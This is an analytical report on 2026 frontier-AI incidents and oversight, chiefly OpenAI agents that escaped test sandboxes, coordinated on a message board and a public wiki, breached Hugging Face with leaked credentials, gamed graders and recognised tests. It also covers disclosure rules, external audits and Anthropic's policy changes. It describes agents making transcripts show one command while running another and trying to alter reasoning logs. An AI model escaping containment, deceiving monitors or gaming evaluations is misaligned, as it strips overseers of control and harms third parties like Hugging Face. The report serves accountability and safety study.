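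OpenAI's own disclosure on 21 July had clearer effects on others. Within days AI executives were demanding details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it. In the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted both companies to check their own records or disclose what they had found there, which is how a disclosure is supposed to affect rivals. In late August the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

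The column on what OpenAI knew is the least certain part of the table. The security company CrowdStrike helped check key findings, but the account of who saw what, and when, is OpenAI's own. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, complains that the report includes essentially none of the involved employees' reasoning. Readers learn that on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, but not why. The staff may have thought the activity harmless, or may have lacked the authority or confidence to interrupt an expensive run. Each explanation would call for a different remedy.

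### Safeguards that did not cover the test

Before the attack, OpenAI had built a monitor that checks agents' actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes down as it works) for signs of misconduct. It ran on most of the company's internal coding work and on many training runs, but not on the hacking tests. The reassuring figures that OpenAI published in March 2026 came from the coding work. They were accurate for that work but did not cover unmonitored agents.

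OpenAI later ran its monitors on the records of the attack and concluded that the system it was using by August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This conclusion is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring since July and, for its investigation, had tuned a monitor to detect the kinds of behaviour that had just occurred. A monitor also only raises an alarm. On 27 June, an alarm had led staff to the right test and message board, but the test continued.

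The company also built a new evaluation that measures how often a model tampers with computer systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI calls such experiments preliminary and did not publish the rate with or without these safeguards in its summary, so the size of the remaining risk is unclear. If 10% of agents tampered without the safeguards, for example, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.1%, or about one agent in a group of 1,200. One agent can still matter when agents share what they find, as on 10 July, when a single agent discovered 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials and posted them where all the others could use them.

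OpenAI had a reason to switch some safeguards off, because a filter that refuses hacking requests would ruin a test of hacking ability. That reason does not apply to a monitor, which can watch a model without changing its behavior, and it applies only weakly to an instruction to stay inside the test environment. OpenAI could apparently have kept both and still learned what it wanted to know.

OpenAI's published safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, may even have required more protection. They call for safeguards against misalignment in some models with high hacking ability. In February critics said that the company had failed to apply these safeguards to an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that they were required only when high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which that model had not shown.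 Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet even this narrower reading. Publishing the policy did not settle whether it covered a research model in an internal test.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. At a briefing in late September, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, warned that companies often run their most powerful models internally without important safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. Chan did not tie the warning to a particular case, but the companies' own statements support it. Anthropic said that its Claude models were running without the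 monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. A system card can accurately describe a model with its public safeguards on but include little about the months when the company ran it internally without them.

Monitoring has its own limits. Manning said that agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the record of their reasoning. OpenAI agrees that they tried, but says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scoring. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". If Chan is right, OpenAI's estimate of what its monitor would have caught deserves some caution, because that estimate also depends on automated review of such records.

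### The wiki incident

While some agents were using the message board inside OpenAI, others took over DSEwiki, a public German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. AI agents posted there roughly 17,000 times between 24 May and 22 June 2026, and left about a thousand more posts elsewhere. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents used the wiki to share answers to timed tasks that involved looking things up online. Some also shared ways to get around the restrictions on their test environments. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting posts, and backup pages soon appeared.

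The public learned about the episode from outsiders. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them on 4 September. The agents had posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

Visitors from OpenAI's own network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and the editing stopped a day later. This suggests, but does not prove, that someone at OpenAI found the wiki and stopped the agents. If so, OpenAI controlled this outbreak more than ten weeks before anyone published it, so control doesn't depend on publication. But only the posts on the wiki stopped. Five days later, the company's monitoring detected agents coordinating on the internal message board.

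"Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," OpenAI wrote to explain its silence, meaning that it reported such behaviour in research publications and system cards. It saw the wiki posts as another example of misconduct it had already documented in research on its coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, however, and disclosed it the day after discovering its own role.

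OpenAI's label for an event affected how quickly the public heard about it and who inside the company dealt with it. Staff can write up a research finding when they have time, and they may reasonably decide that a second example of a known behaviour adds little to the first. A security incident brings in people who can shut systems down and who have to consider the people affected. Because OpenAI had already published the behaviour, the wiki posts may have seemed less urgent. OpenAI's paper on similar agents made no difference to the moderator who was deleting thousands of posts by hand.

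It is unclear how much OpenAI's managers knew during the summer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* cites a Reuters report in which two anonymous people said the company had learned of the incident weeks before it became public. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the findings before publication. That complaint is a weak excuse if the company already knew about the posts.

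OpenAI also argued that nobody had a clear standard for reporting this kind of misalignment. This is only partly true, because OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. But as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* acknowledges, a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

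### The disclosure process of September 2026

On 16 September, less than two weeks after the wiki report, OpenAI announced a process for disclosing misalignment. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then review. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, usually of complex cases involving other organisations, will take longer. The company may issue a first notice before its investigation ends, but security and legal obligations can delay publication of the details. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can take the matter to senior leadership.

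If somebody had flagged the message board on 26 May, about when the internal team saw it, the 12-day track would have required publication by around 11 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Tracing the agents' internet access would have shown that they were already using leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but Hugging Face could have used the warning to look for other leaked credentials.

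But Hugging Face's involvement would probably have moved the case to the slowest track, and the wiki incident would probably have gone there too. Taking more time over such cases is reasonable, because a careless announcement can expose a flaw that the other organisation has not yet fixed. A private warning avoids that problem and can go out the same day. A deadline for private warnings would therefore help the people affected by an incident more than a deadline for publication.

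The process is also weak at the start, because the deadlines don't help until an employee recognises something as worth reporting. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June might not have flagged it. Opening the process to every employee makes this failure less likely, because it takes only one worried person to make a report. The right of appeal is more limited. Appeals stay inside the company, so they offer little to someone who disagrees with senior leadership.

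OpenAI released six cases with the announcement, all from training runs or unreleased research models. In one, a model in the same family as GPT-6 Astra added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it wrote for itself during long tasks. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, and some of the instructions told the model to ignore its developers. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly wrote notes about concealing mistakes and inventing missing data. Another model searched public code for leaked access keys and used one while looking for company earnings figures. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up.

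In the other cases, models put data where it did not belong. Twice, models uploaded material from their tasks to public file-sharing sites without asking the user, either to cite it or to search for an image. A group of agents told to use only local files uploaded a workbook so that other agents could fetch it. During training, models also used the internal software service to exchange requests and answers, a behavior that later spread in the hacking tests.

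OpenAI reported no serious harm from any of these cases, and a company could easily have kept them private. They are useful mainly to other developers, but some were old. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behaviour OpenAI had observed in the previous six months, whereas Fried and Sabin date the earliest upload to October 2025. Both may be right if OpenAI found that upload only when it searched old records after the July attack. In that case, the public learned of it 11 months after it happened, and a deadline of six business days would have made almost no difference.

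OpenAI's announcement said that decisions about AI development should rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*). The six reports only partly meet that standard, because OpenAI selected and described the cases. In the wiki case, outsiders could count the posts, read them and check their dates because the agents had left them on somebody else's website.

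### The training error disclosed in May

OpenAI had handled a different problem better in May 2026, when it disclosed a training error that could have weakened its ability to monitor its models. Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while the model writes down what it is really doing, so an error that interferes with this can make every later check less reliable. *AI News*, a post on a community website and a rather thin source, describes automated detection, internal fixes and an outside review, and reports that customers did not need to do anything.

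In this case, OpenAI detected its mistake, fixed it and then disclosed it, as it should have. The mistake lay in a process that the company controlled, there was no victim to notify, and the responsible staff evidently understood what the automated check had found. In the summer, by contrast, the people who first saw the message board could not stop the tests. The May disclosure was useful to outsiders, particularly other developers that might make the same mistake, but it was the internal check that reduced the risk. Companies also have more reason to publish errors that they handled well, so one good example does not show how they handle errors in general.

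### Would basic security have been enough?

Fried and Sabin report that many security specialists think ordinary precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. Much in OpenAI's account of the summer supports this view. Test environments that were supposed to be isolated all depended on one internal service that could reach the internet. Staff had direct evidence of a problem on 27 June and again on 5 July. After the attack, OpenAI cut its research environment off from the service entirely, a step that required no progress in AI alignment.

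Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, answered, "I think it's a combination." In Chen's view, the company had insufficient security controls and its models improved faster than it expected. There is evidence for the second explanation too. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws and got back onto the internet only about two days after OpenAI rebuilt the service. They also gained access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Some were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Precautions that work against a careless employee may not work against hundreds of agents that constantly look for weaknesses and may attack the monitoring itself.

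Training had made the problem worse. In one run that contributed to the main research model, agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often, and some earned rewards for it. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received full credit. Better network security would have kept such agents away from Hugging Face but would not have removed their tendency to probe for ways around restrictions.

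*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* goes further and argues that the company wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. For the July attack, the security specialists probably have the better case, since an environment with no path to the internet would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents tried to do. The critic's argument is stronger for models in ordinary use. Customers want agents that browse the web, log in to services and work with other agents, and nobody can isolate a model from everything it needs for its job. The model's own conduct matters much more there, and OpenAI says the industry has not solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

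### New safeguards, and a second escape

After the attack, OpenAI paused a major form of training on its latest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and alignment. It began to require monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in training or tests. Under a revised rule for severe alarms, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the attack.

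In late September OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from a test environment again, and it paused training for the second time in three months, Gioino reports. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a frank and detailed report on the hazard, with a plan to fix it. The company was still introducing its new controls, so the second escape doesn't prove that they fail, but it shows that disclosing a hazard and planning a fix may not immediately prevent a similar incident. This time, at least, OpenAI stopped training and told the public itself.

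In November OpenAI described a more complete system. Its *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on 9 November. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and after release it adds protection against misuse. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training takes place without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

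In July, OpenAI needed four days from the first alert to shut down the known workloads of the research models, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Comparing this with the new system's 35 seconds somewhat overstates the improvement, since stopping a known task is easier than finding every copy of a model. The extension to research is the most important change, because the safeguards had been missing there. Outsiders still have only OpenAI's description of the measures. The company had also tested and validated the environment that its agents escaped from in July, so results from realistic drills would be more convincing than a list of controls. Of the measures it describes, the automatic stop is the most relevant to what went wrong, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, and on 27 June the staff on duty saw no need to give one.

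## Disclosure and independent evaluation

Readers have only OpenAI's own account of its new controls, and most other published evidence about frontier models also comes from the companies that built them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such publications cannot justify trust on their own, because companies have good reasons to keep some important details secret, only experts can understand much of the rest, and companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. Several of the paper's authors have a stake in its recommendation because they work for organisations that might carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

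Their diagnosis fits the events of 2026 well, though. They warn of "portfolio blindness", which means checking a company's best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. OpenAI's monitoring figures of March 2026, which left out the hacking tests, are a good example. OpenAI's own *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason to bring in outsiders.

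### Four levels of assurance

Checks on a developer's claims differ mainly in how far into the company the checker can see.

| Level | Access | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden | Nearest audit level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own report | Whatever the company publishes | Whether the argument holds together and fits other public evidence | Unpublished results, and whether the tests happened as described | Below AAL-1 |
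| Outside tests of the released model | The product, sometimes with extra versions | How the model behaves on tests that the company did not write | Unreleased models and internal safeguards | Below AAL-1, or AAL-1 with extra access |
| Outside review of internal evidence | Documents, records or internal models that the company agrees to share | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Whatever the company did not share | AAL-1, with parts of AAL-2 |
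| Assessors inside the company | Training records, internal models and some staff, within an agreed scope | Whether practice matches the description | Everything outside the scope, and skilled deception | Parts of AAL-2 |

The last column refers to the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. Even the lowest, AAL-1, requires more access than the public has. Over a few weeks or months, the auditor tests several versions of a model with safety filters on and off, reads its reasoning and sees a limited amount of internal information. An audit at this level can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

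An AAL-2 audit takes months. Auditors interview staff in several departments, read records of past incidents and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. They can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but still assume that nobody is deliberately deceiving them. At AAL-3, they work with the company for years and may examine anything, including internal messages about safety. An AAL-4 audit should work even if the company is trying hard to cheat, and the paper compares it to verifying an arms treaty.

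The paper recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. It projected that AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027. It estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, but it called these figures very uncertain. These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, so cost alone does not explain why such audits are rare.

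### Tests of released models

Gray Swan's public tracker needs only access to developers' products, not their further cooperation. By early December 2026, Gray Swan had measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. For four models added in November, the rates ranged from 0.8% to 18.6%. One Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated more than twice as often as another, Gemini 4 Neon, so a customer can't judge a model by its developer alone.

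A system card rarely allows this kind of comparison, since each company chooses its own tests. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that developers don't train on them. But the tracker doesn't show why Hydrogen and Neon differ. The explanation is probably in training records that only Google has. The tracker also can't cover a model that a company keeps to itself, such as the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack.

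A published attack success rate needs careful interpretation because an attacker can try many times. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to talk models into breaking their rules. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If every attempt had the same independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who tried 300 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 59%. Whether that matters depends on how quickly the company notices and blocks such a person, an internal control that the contest does not test.

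Competitors can also test each other. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Each company knew what problems to look for and had little commercial reason to flatter the other, though knowing that its rival was about to publish a similar report may have softened its criticism. Neither could see how the other had trained its models or used them internally.

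METR (2026) had somewhat better access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the model's unedited reasoning, a version with its guardrails removed, and answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so much that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. eWEEK's July 2026 report on the test gives 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

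METR published this on 26 June. The next day a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board, and two weeks later agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's test had found the relevant tendency in that model, but it could not have revealed that OpenAI's test environment had a route to the internet, because METR was testing the model, not that environment.

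### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so its published score may not reflect how it behaves in real use. Suppose a coding agent cheats in 10% of runs when it believes the work is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its published cheating rate will be 10% × 0.1, or 1%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests but is otherwise unchanged, the published rate will fall to 0.5%, which looks like progress even though the agent cheats just as often in customers' work.

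Rankings can be wrong for the same reason. A competing agent that cheats in 6% of real work but recognises only half of all tests would score 3%. It would look three times worse than the first agent, even though it is safer to use.

The 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research supports this worry, since a model took more covert actions when the researchers removed its reasoning about a possible test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes later joint work which found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly put satisfying the grader ahead of doing what the user asked. That is a reason to be especially suspicious of such models' test scores.

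The error can also go in the other direction. In a hacking exercise, a model may attack a target because it assumes that nothing there is real. It is unclear whether Claude Mythos 5 made this assumption in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, when it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

The institute and Anthropic each published an account in October. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that no harm resulted. The institute's staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, but when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This makes the innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that suspects a test may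 not believe what the tester says.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* notes that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic could have blamed this set-up, but it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute treated the event as its own incident and investigated it. Both accounts describe a serious failure by the model, though each publisher had a reason to focus on the other's mistakes. Their agreement makes that conclusion more credible than either account would on its own.

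In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often and wrote more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. Counting how often a model mentions a test would not show which explanation is right, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by examining work the model did outside of tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists test recognition among three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may also arise during internal deployment, long before release, and many depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Only someone with access to the company's records can examine those monitors and procedures.

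### Reviews of internal evidence

An outside reviewer can help even without seeing all the data. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). In May 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI models speed up the development of more powerful ones. METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

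Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the way it divided and framed the questions, and earlier research in which people had answered similar surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

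A lay reader of the original report would probably have missed these faults, and a company has little reason to point them out. A weak argument does not mean that the risk is high, though, since Anthropic's conclusion could have been right for reasons it did not give. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report depended heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had seen some of this evidence during other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

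In November, METR followed up on the possibility it had raised in May by publishing an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment worried people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation.

Reviewers can also get access to models that no customer has used. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR was studying the risk from AI agents used inside these companies, a risk that a public tracker can't measure. The report also states that the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because readers otherwise can't tell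 whether a gap in the text hides a trade secret or the main finding.

### What outsiders added on the Hugging Face attack

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* notes that the investigation gave new details of how the agents communicated. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments to others, and wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate instead of trying to own everything. Some agents risked spoiling their own tasks by running experiments to learn something useful for the group.

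The most important addition is that agents had worked out how to make their transcript show one command while they ran another. This matters to anyone who plans to rely on monitoring. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such a substitution, always in small experiments that were easy to spot. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it saw no successful change to its logs, because a log can accurately record a misleading command.

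The outside investigators also improved the evidence by asking for more of it. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. That search would miss agents that used the message board but did not attack anyone. METR pointed out the gap, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for use of the board. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts.

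OpenAI also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, although the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems in the following days. The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's own report before it was published and did not check its claims, so neither report should be taken as confirming the other.

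The evaluators also had to rely on AI because there was so much text. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It once described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

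A footnote in the report shows how much a narrow scope can leave out. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators did not pursue whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, because that was outside the agreed questions. Nine days later, other outsiders published the story of the wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over in May.

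### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and cheating. Goodfire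 will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Much of this resembles AAL-2, but the assessors have much less access than an employee, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges. Sydney Von Arx, one of the people who uncovered the wiki incident, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. Under Apollo's terms, assessors contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

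The audit scheme places the reading of internal messages at AAL-3, so it is unsurprising that a first pilot did not include it. It would have been valuable here, though, because the unanswered question about 27 June is why on-call staff let the hacking test continue, and the answer is more likely to be in their messages than in any document written for an assessor.

The new publication rules are more detailed than those for earlier tests. In June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that, under the new terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how removals affect its conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin,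 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Waiting is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but there is much less reason to delay a finding about a training run that has already ended.

A separate rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off during part of a training run. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The public would then know that a relevant fact exists, so OpenAI could not pretend it had nothing to report. In Dye's model, silence is profitable because a firm can pretend this.

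Transluce faces a more serious restriction, because it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model behaved like the one behind most of the July attack, it could not tell the public. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions if the company's executives have not resolved them. The committee, which Transluce calls independent, is part of OpenAI's own structure, so an assessor who loses an appeal there has nowhere else to appeal.

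The pilots are also short. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because models and safeguards change from week to week. A report covering six weeks from early December may be out of date by the time OpenAI has read it and Transluce has published it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before its own pilot began, Apollo Research warned that such work "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

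### Access, money and independence

Assessors usually refuse fees from the companies they assess, but they still depend on those companies for other support. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models in six days, as much as an entire AAL-1 audit would probably cost. A nonprofit would struggle to buy that much computing for every investigation. Transluce also accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and office space.

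Access is harder to replace than money, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the assessor back. METR's investigators were unusually frank about this. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement during editing and negotiations over redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't see what investigators less worried about future access would have insisted on keeping in the report.

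Goodfire's commercial tie to OpenAI raises doubt about its independence. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but thinks its part of the programme looks much like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that work should not count as an independent audit.

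OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The company can also screen for conflicts among the people Transluce sends, which gives it a say in who assesses it. The most useful safeguard so far is the right to describe the terms. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, although publishing this does not secure the refused access.

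Brundage and colleagues go further and would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit at AAL-3. They also want a body that accredits AI auditors and can withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. Such a body could deter auditors from being lenient, when at present they risk more by being too strict.

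Independent evaluation also depends on people inside the company. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and could weaken work with outside experts. They have an obvious grievance, and they acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The embedded assessors started work within weeks of the firings and will need help from employees who now have to guess what they can safely say.

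## Published reports in place of binding commitments: Anthropic's policy change of 2026

An outside assessor can report that a safeguard is missing, but cannot make the company add it or stop work until it does. A commitment is meant to hold the company to doing one or the other. From 2023 the best-known commitment in the AI industry was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company appeared to promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise and committed to publishing regular reports on risk instead.

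### What the earlier versions promised

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards the company would need at each. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 2.2 (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

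The promise had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog. At first Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made this much easier. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, though it would then have to press the American government to act. The clause was in a footnote. Many people thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

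Anthropic could also change the policy itself. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy allowed six months, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. In May 2025, the same month it first released a model under ASL-3, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers protections against model theft, so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The change was reasonable, since the main concern at that level was large numbers of users misusing a model, not a few employees stealing one. But because Anthropic could rewrite a requirement in the month it took effect, the policy did not bind the company very tightly.

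By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the next threshold, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway, and two weeks later its new policy abolished the threshold.

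### Version 3.0 and its revisions

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
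|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Implied pause, with an escape clause | Delay only in certain situations involving competitors | The same, with a statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the industry | Recommended to the industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model can compress two years of progress into one | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of AI |
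| Unredacted Risk Reports go to | No such reports | Staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |
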